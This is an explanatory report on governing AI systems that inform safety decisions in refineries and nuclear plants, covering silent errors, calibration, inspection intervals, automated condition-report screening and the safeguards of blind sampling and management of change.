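# Governing AI that informs safety decisions in hazardous operations

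## Operational safety decisions, AI and errors that raise no alarm

An *operational safety decision* is one that a person or a device makes while a hazardous activity is running, and that changes how likely or how severe an accident is. People who run refineries, hospitals, electricity networks and fleets of driverless cars make these decisions all day. They decide, for example, which vessel to inspect first, which patient needs a doctor now, or which power line to switch off before a windstorm. Choosing when to measure the wall of a ten-year-old pipe with hot oil inside is an operational safety decision, whereas choosing the wall's thickness when the pipe is new is a design decision.

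Software that has learned from past data now plays a part in many of these choices. An *AI decision system* is a system with a learned model whose output ranks, screens, recommends or takes an operational decision. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies point out in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that engineers have used machine learning and statistical models in critical infrastructure for many years. Language models and agents that can act on their own are newer.

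The output of such a system usually affects decisions beyond those of the person who first reads it. A planner copies an inspection date into a schedule, the schedule determines a budget, and a crew is sent elsewhere that month. Each of these is a *downstream decision*, meaning a later decision, by a person or a system, that uses the AI's output as an input. A wrong output may set off an alarm, fail a range check or prompt a colleague to query it, but often none of this happens. A *silent error* is a wrong output that triggers no alarm, rejection or review at the time, so every downstream decision relies on it.

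### Four roles for an AI decision system

An AI decision system can have any of four roles, which differ in how much stands between the model's output and the plant.

- It can screen reports. A model sorts the problem reports that staff at a nuclear power plant file, and people discuss only the ones it marks as important.
- It can score risk. A model estimates how fast each vessel in a refinery is corroding, and planners put the worst at the top of the inspection list.
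- It can advise an operator. A model follows a patient's test results and warns a nurse of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
- It can act within limits. In the experiments of *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), a language model supervises a simulated chemical process and changes its settings after a separate program has validated each change.

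In practice, the roles of advising and deciding overlap. A risk score is advice as long as somebody weighs it against other evidence. Once the planning software converts the score into a date that nobody reviews, the score in effect determines the decision.

CISA and its partners place predictive models near the equipment and language models mostly in the business offices. They warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because such models can fabricate plausible but false data. Researchers have tested that use in the simulated-plant experiments, published eight months later. The warning is reasonable, but it addresses only the newest kind of model. A small, routine corrosion model can also be wrong without anyone noticing, and people are much less likely to suspect it.

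Someone also has to decide which outputs people review. This is usually done with a *confidence threshold*. If the model's stated probability of being right is above the threshold, its output is used without human review. This protects people only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 96% of the outputs with 96% confidence should be right. At a hypothetical site with a threshold of 96%, 500 outputs a week clear it. With good calibration, at most about 20 of them are wrong, and by design nobody reviews them. If those outputs are actually right only 90% of the time, about 50 are wrong, even though the model still reports at least 96% confidence in each.

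*Blind sampling* is one way to find errors that raise no alarm. The operator sends a random sample of automated decisions to people who decide each case afresh, without knowing that it is a check. This guards against *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Ordinary approval records can't show whether reviewers are missing errors. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) observe in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that reviewers who approve most outputs unchanged may have a very good model, or they may have stopped reviewing.

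### What protection layers catch and what they miss

Hazardous plants rely on several safeguards, and the ones that count most in engineers' calculations are independent protection layers. Here, an *independent protection layer* is a safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown system, that works whether or not the AI is right. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives the broader engineering definition: a device, system or action that can keep a scenario from reaching its bad outcome, and that neither the initiating event nor any other layer can impair. The entry also requires the owner to validate, maintain and audit the layer and to control changes to it.

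Engineers check such claims with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They take one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a failed cooling pump and a burst reactor, and ask which safeguards would stop the first from leading to the second. According to AIChE's *LOPA*, a safeguard counts only if it is effective, auditable, and independent of the initiating event and the other protection layers. The consultancy Primatech warns that a safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another, and that mistakes about this are common.

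If a model wrongly advises an operator to close a valve and the operator does so, pressure climbs, a sensor registers the rise, and the shutdown system trips. The shutdown system needs no information about the model to do this. It is a strong defence against errors that quickly push a measured variable out of range, and it is the main reason a bad recommendation in a well-built plant usually ends in lost production.

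A shutdown system trips on readings such as pressure, so it can't detect a badly ranked inspection list. If a model ranks a thinning vessel 40th for inspection when it should be 3rd, pressure, temperature and flow all stay normal, possibly for years. Once a leak has started, the shutdown system may still limit the damage by cutting the flow, but it can't restore the metal the vessel wall has lost.

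Assessing scenarios one at a time can miss a model's combined effect on risk. A model that serves 200 vessels may slightly raise the likelihood of 200 separate scenarios, and no worksheet shows the total. The same model may also affect the protection layers. If it schedules both relief valve tests and vessel inspections, one error can leave the valves and vessels in worse condition than the analysis assumes, and the analysis should no longer credit them as independent. This would be a *common-cause failure*, in which several failures occur at once and share one origin, such as one model used at many sites.

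### Dramatic and silent errors

A control model at a refinery might open a valve at the wrong moment, causing the unit to shut down with a flare visible across the town. A scoring model at the same refinery might give a corrosion rate that is slightly too low.

| | Dramatic error | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Everyone on shift knows | The output looks like any other |
| Time to harm | Seconds to hours | Often months or years; sometimes no harm follows |
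| Decisions affected | Usually one, or a few | Every downstream decision until someone finds the error |
| Traceability | Logs and witnesses point to a moment | Other causes have mixed in by the time harm appears |
| Would incident reporting find it? | Very likely, since there is an incident | Probably not, since nobody has seen anything to report |

A table makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Silent errors give no signal that something is wrong, but how soon they cause harm depends on the hazard. If a sepsis model fails to warn, for example, the patient may suffer within hours.

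Kasneci and Kasneci say that failures of this sort have four features: they are plausible, they are spread over several components and people, they build up over time, and they weaken the mechanisms that would have caught them. The fourth arises because a model that is nearly always right earns trust, so people check its rare wrong outputs less carefully than they would have in the first month. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, and it does not estimate how common the pattern is. The pattern fits what psychologists know about automation bias, but its frequency in hazardous plants is an open question.

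Harm is also hard to trace to an AI system that only informs a human decision. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, distinguishes direct harm, as when an AI system drives a car, from indirect harm, as when it informs a clinician who makes the final decision. In the indirect case, an investigator finds a human decision at the end of the chain and has to reconstruct whether the model's output changed it, often when nobody can readily explain how the model works.

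### A corrosion estimate that is 10% too low

The following example is invented, but its inspection rule is real. The rule comes from API 510, the American Petroleum Institute's inspection code for pressure vessels. As reproduced in SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies*, it limits the period between internal inspections to half the vessel's remaining life or 10 years, whichever is less, unless a risk-based assessment justifies a different interval. Halving the remaining life leaves room for error in the corrosion estimate, though it annoys people who have good data. Inspectioneering (2017), a trade journal, lists among common mistakes the assumption that a vessel fit for the next production run can wait until the end of that run for inspection. A vessel with seven years of life left would survive a five-year run, but half its remaining life is three and a half years, so it would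 normally need an internal inspection before the run ended.

Suppose a model estimates corrosion rates well for every vessel on a site except those made of one steel, for which its estimates are 10% low. One vessel of that steel has 3 mm of wall above the minimum thickness, at which the owner must repair or retire it. The wall loses 0.30 mm a year, but the model estimates 0.27 mm.

- True rate: 3 / 0.30 = 10 years of life, so the interval should be 5 years.
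- Model's rate: 3 / 0.27 = 11.1 years of life, so the interval becomes 5.6 years.

The crew arrives almost seven months late. By then the vessel has lost 1.67 mm and has 1.33 mm to spare, whereas a timely inspection would have found 1.50 mm to spare. No vessel leaks and no instrument shows anything odd, but every vessel of that steel has about 11% less margin than it should. The maintenance department records a small saving because it inspects roughly 10% less often.

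The crew's measurements reveal the error if someone divides the loss of 1.67 mm by the 5.6 years over which it occurred, which gives 0.30 mm a year. On one vessel, the predicted and measured wall thicknesses differ by 0.17 mm, which an inspector could attribute to scatter in the readings. If thirty vessels are all off in the same direction, scatter is a poor explanation, and a safety team can show this statistically, but only if someone compares the results from all thirty.

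Suppose nobody does. The planners enter each new thickness, keep the model's 0.27, and take the longest interval that the code allows:

| Inspection | Spare wall with the true rate | Spare wall with the model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.50 mm | 1.33 mm |
| Second | 0.75 mm | 0.59 mm |
| Third | 0.15 mm | just below zero |

Before the third inspection the remaining life is under four years, and API 510 then allows an interval of up to two years, during which the vessel loses 0.60 mm. With an error of 10%, the vessel has therefore lost all its spare wall after about ten years. It still doesn't leak, because a vessel at its minimum thickness holds pressure, but it no longer has the margin that everyone on site thinks it has.

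Even without AI, one kind of steel escaped attention for years at a refinery. On 6 August 2012 a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees, all of whom escaped, and some 15,000 people in the area later sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Interim Investigation Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013) attributes the rupture to corrosion by sulphur compounds. Between 1976 and 2012, one 52-inch-long component lost an average of 90% of its wall thickness near the rupture. That is about 0.2 mm a year, close to the rate in the invented vessel.

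The steel of that pipe was low in silicon. Chevron (2013) stated afterwards that such steel can corrode at an accelerated rate that existing monitoring locations do not readily detect. Chevron's own specialists had recommended that refineries inspect every component of the susceptible piping, but the company had no formal process to ensure that each refinery did so (CSB, *Status Change Summary*, 2017). A pipe elbow at a Philadelphia refinery failed in a similar way in 2019. The elbow's steel contained more nickel and copper than the adjacent parts (AIHA, *CSB Report Highlights Corrosion Concerns in Refineries' HF Alkylation Units*), and it had corroded faster than they had. According to AIHA's *CSB Links Pipe Corrosion to Massive Explosions, Fire at Philadelphia Refinery*, staff periodically measured the surrounding pipe but never monitored the elbow.

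A model trained on the thickness readings from Philadelphia would have had plenty of data about the neighbouring piping and none about the elbow. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that a model cannot learn what nobody measures, and that later tuning cannot fully make up for the missing data. The two refinery cases cannot show how often a model would go wrong in this way, but they do show that an error confined to a single material can go unnoticed while the average looks fine.

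### Accidents without a broken part

Nobody in the corrosion example makes what a supervisor would call a mistake. The software runs as its makers intended, the planners apply the code correctly, and the crew arrives on the scheduled day, so an investigator looking for a failed component would find very little.

System safety is the branch of engineering that starts from such cases. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, argues that accidents arise from interactions among machines, people and institutions as well as from failed components. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI, the first of which is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of Dobbe's illustrations is the crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway and the Tesla's driver died.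 The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers. It also found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a crossing truck, and that the design let the driver disengage for long periods. The automation worked as designed, and the accident came from its use by that driver on that road.

In Leveson's account of control, a person or machine controlling a process needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a means of acting, a means of observing the state of the process, and a model of how the process behaves. Accidents often occur when that model does not match the process. The controller may then take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long or stop it too soon. The planners at the invented refinery have a goal and a means of acting, but they observe the process only once every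 five years, and their model of it is wrong for one steel. As a result, they take the correct action at the wrong time.

Another lesson is that systems tend to migrate toward states of higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and that people can anticipate this if they watch the right indicators. An inspection department that has made 10% fewer visits for several years without a leak will find it hard to defend its headcount. Dobbe recommends audits, investigations and reporting systems as feedback against this migration. Audits have to find most silent errors, because an investigation needs an event and a report needs somebody who has noticed something.

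A fair objection is that Leveson prefers firm constraints to low probabilities, whereas engineers can describe a learned model's behaviour largely in error rates. Dobbe calls it naive to expect these methods to transfer easily to AI. Habli allows for both constraints and probabilities. He defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, so someone must estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and the people exposed to it must have a say in what is acceptable. It is probably sensible for an operator to measure the error rate and also specify the states that the plant must never enter, whatever that rate is.

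### Governing such a system, and what "predictable" means

In practice, an operator governs an AI decision system when it has written down six things and acts on them. Aviation, industrial and European rules make some of these legal duties, while CISA's guidance is voluntary.

The *operating conditions* (for road vehicles, the operational design domain) are the stated range of conditions in which the owner has shown that the system works and in which the owner allows its use. For the corrosion model, this would be a list of steels, temperatures and sulphur contents. A steel with too few readings would be left off the list, which on its own might have prevented the error in the example above.

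The next step is to set a tolerated error rate, with separate limits for overestimates and underestimates for each steel. Had the model's estimate been 10% high, at 0.33 mm a year, the interval would have been 4.5 years and the owner would have paid for an early inspection. An underestimate would have delayed the inspection, and more metal would have been lost by then than the model predicted. The direction of error is easy to overlook. CISA and its partners work through a fictional case of AI-planned maintenance for a generator, and the only risk they list is replacing equipment too early, not too late. Their measures of success include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance cost, and a model that made the intervals too long without anyone noticing would do well on cost for a while.

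The system needs a named owner, because the vendor, integrator, data team and plant may each assume that another is monitoring it. Kasneci and Kasneci call for named responsibility from end to end. The system also needs a *fallback*, which is what it or its operators do when the AI is unavailable, its output is uncertain, or it is outside its operating conditions. Here, an inspector could calculate the rate from the last two thickness readings. CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI methods, and warn that staff who rely on AI lose the manual skills a fallback depends on. The inspector therefore needs to practise this calculation from time to time when nothing is wrong.

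Monitoring is meant to detect *drift*, a change after deployment in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that makes a model less accurate. For example, when a refinery switches to crude oil with more sulphur, its pipes corrode at a different rate, and a model trained on the old crude will predict that rate less accurately. Part of the defence is *management of change*, the formal review of a change to equipment, procedure or software before it takes effect. Both the new crude and a retrained model should go through this review. As an example of monitoring, CISA describes an algorithm that detects outliers in a maintenance model's predictions. Such an algorithm would catch a wild value but miss a uniform 10% error for one type of steel, because all the values for that steel would shift together and none would stand out.

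Someone needs the authority to stop the system and needs to know beforehand what would justify stopping it. Kasneci and Kasneci want owners to tie the criteria for withdrawing a system to concrete failure thresholds. CISA and its partners tell owners to specify in vendor contracts when AI features can be switched off, and to give the operator control over this. A shift supervisor who must first prove that the model is wrong does not really have this authority, because proof of a silent error comes late.

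A system is *predictable* if its behaviour stays within these statements, even if it makes errors. Suppose two models sort vessels into urgent and not urgent. The first is wrong for 3% of vessels, in every steel and every year, and its owner has stated this and planned the inspections around it. The second is wrong for only 1%, but nearly all of its errors fall on one steel that nobody has listed as a problem. The second model would score higher on a benchmark, but the first is predictable, which makes it the better choice for a plant with hot oil in its pipes.

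## Sorting problem reports at nuclear power plants

US nuclear power plants run *corrective action programs*, in which staff report problems and managers make sure they are fixed. Anyone who notices something wrong, such as a dripping valve or a missing signature, files a short *condition report*. A single plant may collect 9,000 of these in a year. Most are trivial, but a few describe the early stage of a serious failure, and the two kinds of report can read much the same.

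Screeners read each condition report and label its significance, meaning how badly the problem could affect safety, reliability or the plant's standing with its regulator. This label determines how thoroughly the plant looks for the cause. Screeners also set a priority and assign the problem to a group, which determines when the repair happens and who makes it. They often add trend codes, which are tags that analysts count to see, for instance, whether one type of pump keeps failing.

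The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on the same records. Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), an inspection procedure in force since 1 September, inspectors judge how well a plant identifies, prioritises, evaluates and corrects its problems. They choose many of their cases from the plant's lists, audits and trend reports. One wrong label can therefore delay a repair, distort a trend and keep a problem out of an inspector's sample.

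Some utilities now let a model assign the labels. The main document on how to design such a system is *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body. Nuclearn, a company that sells software of this kind, wrote it under contract. The two principal investigators, B. Fox and J. Vincent, share their names with the founders in Nuclearn (2026), a press release that lists "CAP AI" among the company's products. Nuclearn could therefore benefit from the guide's advice that utilities consider hiring an experienced vendor. The guide does, however, openly describe what goes wrong and identify which of its figures are anecdotal.

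### One report through an automated screener

Suppose a technician on rounds finds a little oil under a bearing of an auxiliary feedwater pump, a standby pump that supplies water to the steam generators when the main pumps fail. The steps in this invented example follow EPRI's design.

1. The technician types a title and a description and ticks a few boxes, such as whether the problem involves equipment. A supervisor checks the entry.
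2. The plant's records system sends the entry to the screening software. The model may use only what people know at this moment. Old records also contain fields that staff filled in weeks later, and a model that trains on those does very well in tests and fails in service.
3. The software turns the words into numbers. Simple methods count words. Newer ones use neural networks that place "pump", "seal" and "bearing" close together because they occur in similar sentences. Both usually beat hand-written keyword rules. A rule that looks for "high-pressure safety injection" also flags an operator who arrived late for a class about that system.
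4. Separate models predict the separate fields, each with a stated probability. Here the software returns "not significant" with 97% confidence and names mechanical maintenance as the owner with 98%.
5. The software checks whether any rule bars this kind of report from automation, then compares the stated probabilities with the confidence threshold. A report that fails either check goes to the screeners as before.
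6. A random share of the reports that pass also go to the screeners, as a blind sample. The others receive the model's labels and skip the screening committee.

At Utility G, one of the companies that EPRI's survey identifies only by letter, reports that pass go straight to a management review with the labels filled in. Managers can still object, but they see a finished entry and have little reason to doubt it.

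Suppose the same bearing has already leaked twice this year. The technician doesn't know this, so his report doesn't mention it, and "not significant" is a sensible label for what he wrote. Maintenance replaces a gasket six weeks later, and nobody asks why the gaskets keep failing. EPRI says repeat problems are one reason the right level of effort is hard to predict, since managers may want a thorough investigation of a fault that looks minor each time. No later step would reveal that the label was wrong, so this is a silent error.

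### Accuracy when serious reports are rare

EPRI found that significant reports made up less than 1% of the about 410,000 reports filed at Utility A since 2017. The Exelon slides that EPRI cites for this utility, *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Miller and Al Rashdan, 2021), give a slightly higher share of 1.03% (4,210 of 408,846). A program that labeled every report "not significant" would therefore be about 99% accurate but would miss every significant report.

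An earlier talk with the same title, by Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges (2021), deals with an even rarer event, a failure that counts under the Maintenance Rule. This NRC regulation requires plants to monitor whether maintenance keeps important equipment working, and engineers search condition reports for such failures. A model that labeled every report "no failure" would be 99.8% accurate, so the team measured the share of real failures a model missed and the share of its alarms that were false. In testing, a neural network alone missed 6% of failures, and 3% of its alarms were false. Combining it with a second text model cut misses to 2% but raised the share of alarms that were false to 20%.

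Applied to 100,000 reports that contain 200 real failures, those rates would give:

| | Always "no failure" | Neural network alone | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures missed | 200 | 12 | 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 6 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.98% | 99.95% |

The neural network alone is more accurate than the combined model, but it misses three times as many failures. The combined model's 43 extra false alarms take some engineering time, but finding eight more failures is worth it. The team chose to accept false alarms to avoid misses.

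The routing rule is harder to defend. Reports that score above 80% go to a committee, those between 50% and 80% go to a system engineer, and those below 50% get no further review. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, a report at 45% would have nearly an even chance of describing a real failure, yet it would get no further review. The low miss rate suggests that few real failures scored in that range, but the slides give no calibration figures.

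Utility D put an imperfect model into service at a plant that files about 9,000 reports a year. A group of five or six people met four times a week to screen reports, with input from 20 to 30 others, at a cost of about $112 a report. The plant trained IBM's Watson software on 750 old reports in which staff had marked the key phrases. In the pilot, the software got both priority and severity right for 62.1% of reports. After more training and feedback, this rose to 80.0%, with 96.9% on priority alone and 83.1% on severity alone.

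If that rate held, about 1,800 reports a year would have at least one of their two labels wrong. The 96.9% is also hard to interpret, because EPRI does not say how many of the plant's reports were in the more common priority class. The guide itself describes pilots that attracted interest with 90% accuracy on data where always giving the same answer would have been right 88% of the time.

In August 2020 the plant's screeners began to "grade by exception", which normally means that people step in only where a label looks wrong. EPRI puts the new cost at about $13 a report. Most of the saving comes from using less of people's time, but the same people must find the wrong labels in one in five reports. Automation bias makes those errors harder to catch. Utility E ran a pilot with similar accuracy, about 79%, and judged that accuracy too low to automate anything.

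Utility G went more slowly. It handles about 20,000 reports a year, and from autumn 2019 to summer 2021 its model only made recommendations. By the time of the survey, the utility fully automated about 20% of reports and claimed 100% accuracy on severity. EPRI doesn't explain how the utility measured this, and a perfect score on a small sample would not rule out rare errors.

### Where to set the threshold

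EPRI derives the confidence threshold from cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model's label is right, *V* the saving from a right automated label, and *C* the cost of a wrong one. Over many reports with the same *p*, the plant gains *pV* per report on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. Automation pays when the gain exceeds the loss:

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*)

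In EPRI's example, a correct label saves $100 and a wrong one costs $2,400, so the confidence threshold is 2,400 / 2,500 = 96%. If 100 reports are labeled with 96% confidence, the 96 correct labels save $9,600 and the four wrong ones cost $9,600, so the plant breaks even. At 95% confidence, it would save $9,500 and lose $12,000.

The result depends heavily on the $2,400 figure. A wrong label may mean that staff have to relabel the report later or that they spend too much effort on a minor problem. They may also spend too little effort on a real one, which can lead to repeat events and equipment failures. As errors accumulate, staff stop trusting the program, the NRC becomes less accommodating, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own oversight body, may give the plant a lower rating.

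According to EPRI, utilities usually count only the direct cost of an error, such as relabelling and misdirected labour. The justification is that a plant should keep its error rate low enough that compounding harms never arise. This is circular, because the plant needs the cost to choose the threshold, and the threshold largely determines how many errors get through.

Suppose instead that a wrong label costs $100,000, perhaps because the neglected bearing eventually destroys the pump. The threshold rises to 100,000 / 100,100, or 99.9%. A plant that kept its threshold at 96% would lose about $390,000 on every 100 reports labeled with 96% confidence. Few wrong labels cost this much, but even rare expensive ones can raise the threshold. If 99 of every 100 wrong labels cost $2,400 each and the other costs $1 million, the average cost is about $12,400 and the threshold is 99.2%.

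A single cost figure also does not reflect the direction of the error. People waste some hours if the model labels a minor problem significant, but a fault may stay in the plant if it labels a significant problem minor. Separate thresholds for the two labels would address this, as the corrosion model in the previous section needed separate limits for overestimates and underestimates. Utility G's team took particular care over adverse conditions that the model might label as not adverse, because the team thought one such error would badly damage the project.

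The formula also assumes good calibration, and EPRI concedes that the stated probabilities are almost always miscalibrated, because real use differs from training. One cause is overfitting, in which a model partly memorises its training data. Overfitting pushes the stated probabilities towards 0% or 100%, so more of the wrong labels come with very high confidence. A threshold of 99.9% will not catch a wrong label to which the model assigns a probability of 99.95%. EPRI advises starting with very high thresholds and a small share of automated reports, then lowering the thresholds and automating more reports as evidence comes in.

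### Errors across several fields

Each automated field is another chance to be wrong. If a model is right 95% of the time on each field, and errors in different fields are independent, the share of reports with no error at all is:

- with three fields, 0.95³, or about 86%;
- with ten fields, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

For 95% of ten-field reports to be free of errors, the model would have to be correct on each field about 99.5% of the time. Corrective actions make this harder, because one report may need several, each with its own fields and sometimes hundreds of possible values.

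The independence of errors across fields is an assumption. If a vague description caused the model to get every field wrong at once, the errors would be concentrated in fewer reports, and more reports would have none. Utility D's figures allow a rough check. Multiplying its accuracies for priority and severity gives 80.5%, and the software got both right in 80.0% of reports. For the pilot, the product is 62.8% and the observed figure is 62.1%. These results are close to what independent errors would produce, but they cover only one plant and two fields.

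When the model sends a report to the wrong group, that group sends it back. EPRI notes that departments are used to this because human screeners often choose the wrong owner too. Nobody has a similar reason to send back a report whose significance is rated too low, because a lower rating means less work. A count of corrected fields will therefore include many wrong owners but few significance ratings that were too low, which are the errors that matter most.

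### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is a bypass rule, which sends certain reports to people whatever the model's confidence. EPRI suggests such rules for reports that mention safety culture and for those that auditors write, and it expects many plants to keep the most serious conditions under human review. But rules based on a report's wording or author can miss a critical report that contains no alarming words, such as the one about the leaking bearing. EPRI also recommends a detector that prevents automatic processing of reports unlike any in the training data. This helps with new kinds of problems, but not with an oil leak, which resembles thousands of earlier ones.

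Blind sampling works without anyone having to recognise the dangerous report in advance. The software first selects the reports it would automate, stores its labels, and sends a random sample of those reports for ordinary screening. It then compares its labels with the screeners'. The sample has to come from reports above the confidence threshold, because sampling the uncertain ones would not reveal errors in the reports that are automated. Screeners should not see the model's labels, because seeing them would encourage agreement.

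EPRI recommends a long-term sampling rate of 5–10%, with a higher rate for a new system or after a large change. At Utility G's volume, 5–10% would be roughly 200 to 400 reports a year. If errors are rare, a sample of that size can go a long time without including one.

Screeners make mistakes too. EPRI estimates anecdotally that people get 1–2% of the most important fields wrong, and more than 25% of trend codes. Some errors are typing mistakes, but two competent screeners may also disagree about whether a problem is minor or significant. Suppose a plant wants 99.9% accuracy on significance and compares the model's answers with the screeners' on a sample of 1,000 reports. A model that meets the target makes about one error, while the screeners make 10 to 20. Nearly all the disagreements would then be human mistakes, and the plant would need a second, independent opinion on each before attributing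 the error to the model. If the model has learned a mistake from the screeners, the two will agree and the sample won't show it.

EPRI argues that software need not be perfect, since people also make errors, and recommends comparing the model with the manual process. That comparison is fair, but equal error rates can still leave a plant with quite different risks. One model will tend to treat every similar leak the same way, so its errors are probably less scattered than those of a changing group of people.

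EPRI also suggests saving a copy of each report when the software labels it and comparing that copy with the final version. This comparison reveals only the errors that somebody has corrected, although the guide calls it an effective way to catch all errors.

The model's labels can also become training data. Suppose the model labels the first bearing leak "not significant" and the plant later retrains it on records that include that label. Retraining uses the model's guess as the correct answer, so the model may give the next leak the same label with more confidence, making the label more likely to clear the threshold. EPRI calls this a positive feedback loop and tells plants to exclude automated labels from retraining.

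Excluding automated reports from the training data leaves mainly the difficult reports that people handled, which gives the model a distorted picture of the rest. Without a blind sample, the plant gets no new human labels for the reports it automates. The sample corrects the distortion if the plant weights it properly. If 4,000 reports qualify for automation and people screen 400 of them, each of the 400 should count ten times.

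Utility G has automated all of its trend coding since mid-2019. EPRI considers this acceptable because a wrong trend code does little harm. That's true for a single report, but analysts also use trend codes to find repeated problems, such as a bearing that has leaked three times. If the model codes the three leaks differently, the codes won't show the pattern.

The last of these safeguards is a configuration record, which stores the threshold, the exact model version, the available labels, the settings and the input data for every automated report. The record is useful only after somebody has found a first error. If an engineer eventually notices the bearing, for example, the plant can rerun the same model version and look for other reports that it misjudged in the same way.

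In 2022 few plants seem to have followed this advice. EPRI found no specific quality control methods in any of the projects it surveyed. It also states that none of them had monitoring, although it reports elsewhere that Utility A did. The guide is also inconsistent about whether monitoring is needed. It says that a system without auditing and monitoring has a high risk of failure, but in discussing costs it suggests that a plant can save money by omitting monitoring if it manages the risks in other ways.

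### When a department changes its name

A model can perform worse even when the reactor, the software and the threshold stay the same. EPRI gives the example of a plant that renames "Mechanical Maintenance B" as "Valve Maintenance One". Human screeners hear about the change and adjust within days. The model was trained on years of reports in which the old name appeared with certain equipment, problems and outcomes, but none of those reports used the new name.

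Depending on its design, the model may ignore the unfamiliar name and rely on the remaining fields, or it may use the word "valve", which appeared in thousands of unrelated training reports. In either case the probabilities shift a little, and some reports cross the threshold that would not have crossed it before. The model also can't assign work to a group created after it was trained, so it keeps assigning that work to the old one.

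EPRI expects the most severe effect on the software that moves data between systems, which may stop working if a field disappears. That would be inconvenient but safe, because the reports would go back to the screeners. The model is likely to keep running with slightly lower accuracy. Some performance measures may stop updating when a field disappears, so an operator could see a steady line on the dashboard and conclude that nothing is wrong.

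The remedies are simple if someone knows about the change beforehand. The plant can translate the new name into the old one before the model receives it, or send every report with the new name to people until it has enough examples to retrain the model. Utility G revised its change process so that the owner of an automated system adds notes to the plant procedures that the system depends on. An employee who later edits one of those procedures sees the note and sends the owner a change form. Management of change then covers the organisation chart as well.

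Models show the same sensitivity when they are used at another company. Alvey and colleagues found that a model trained on one utility's reports scored 84% on those reports and 77% on a second utility's. The second utility's model scored 90% on its own reports and 75% on the first utility's. A combined model that used fewer fields did at least as well on each utility's reports as that utility's own model, which suggests that the separate models had partly learned habits specific to each utility. A utility that buys a model trained elsewhere should therefore test it on its own reports before relying on the vendor's figures.

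### Plants and the regulator in 2025 and 2026

The financial case for automation remains strong. *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) estimates that screening costs $1.53 million a year for each reactor unit and that AI could save $0.88 million of that. The saving is calculated from estimated hours for each step, and no plant has recorded it. The paper lists sparse labels and inconsistent data among the obstacles, which are much the same problems that the earlier projects had.

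The most visible launch of 2026 is a search tool, Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that the tool was available across the North American fleet, after a pilot with users including Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors. It answers questions from industry documents and finds accounts of similar events at other plants, but it does not rate the significance of problem reports or let them bypass committee review. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered AI for their operations this year and that most have accepted. This is evidence that plants are widely adopting AI, but not that they are using it to screen problem reports automatically.

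A product that Nuclearn launched in July helps engineers diagnose alarms by combining sensor readings with work history, operator logs and condition reports. The company says that several plants already use it. Condition reports therefore inform decisions about running equipment. If such a tool also reads the labels on those reports, a wrong label from the screening model could affect how an engineer interprets an alarm years later. The company claims that the product speeds up diagnosis but gives no error rates.

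The NRC has reduced one of its checks on how plants handle problems. Since 2002 a team had inspected this at each plant every two years. In May 2026 the commission changed the interval to three years and narrowed the scope to the corrective action program. In September it cut the allotted hours to fit a one-week visit, usually by two inspectors. A plant like Utility D's would file about 27,000 reports between team visits. Other inspectors still review trends twice a year and follow seven to nine selected issues in depth.

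The NRC procedure does not mention AI, but inspectors can record a weakness if a plant assigns the wrong significance to a serious condition, or repeatedly sets priorities that do not match the safety importance of its problems. In some cases they look back at least five years, particularly where ageing matters, as with pipe erosion. This gives them a chance of finding errors that looked harmless in individual reports.

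The commission's own use of AI is at an early stage. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that the official inventory has only four entries because the agency grouped many uses together, and that most of those uses are still pilots. One of the two entries listed as deployed is an internal chatbot, launched in August 2025. The agency is also rewriting its AI strategy. Its chief AI officer, quoted in FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, wants inspectors to spend less time on administrative work.

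Exelon had a similar aim for its side of the inspection. In their November 2021 slides, Alvey and colleagues proposed using what they learned from automated screening to find trends for inspectors, and sharing data through a portal. This could save both sides a lot of searching. But if one model labelled the bearing leak as minor and also left it out of the inspectors' material, the plant's screening and the regulator's check would both miss it. Inspectors can guard against this by drawing some reports at random from the full database, including ones the software marked as not significant.

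## Supervising a chemical process: a simulated plant and a real distillation column

Several people handle a condition report before a wrong label on it affects a pump, but when AI supervises a chemical process, its output can change a flow within minutes, so the checks on it have to work at that speed. Engineers have tried AI supervision in a simulated plant, using language models, and on a distillation column in Japan, where a learned controller has set two valves since 2022.

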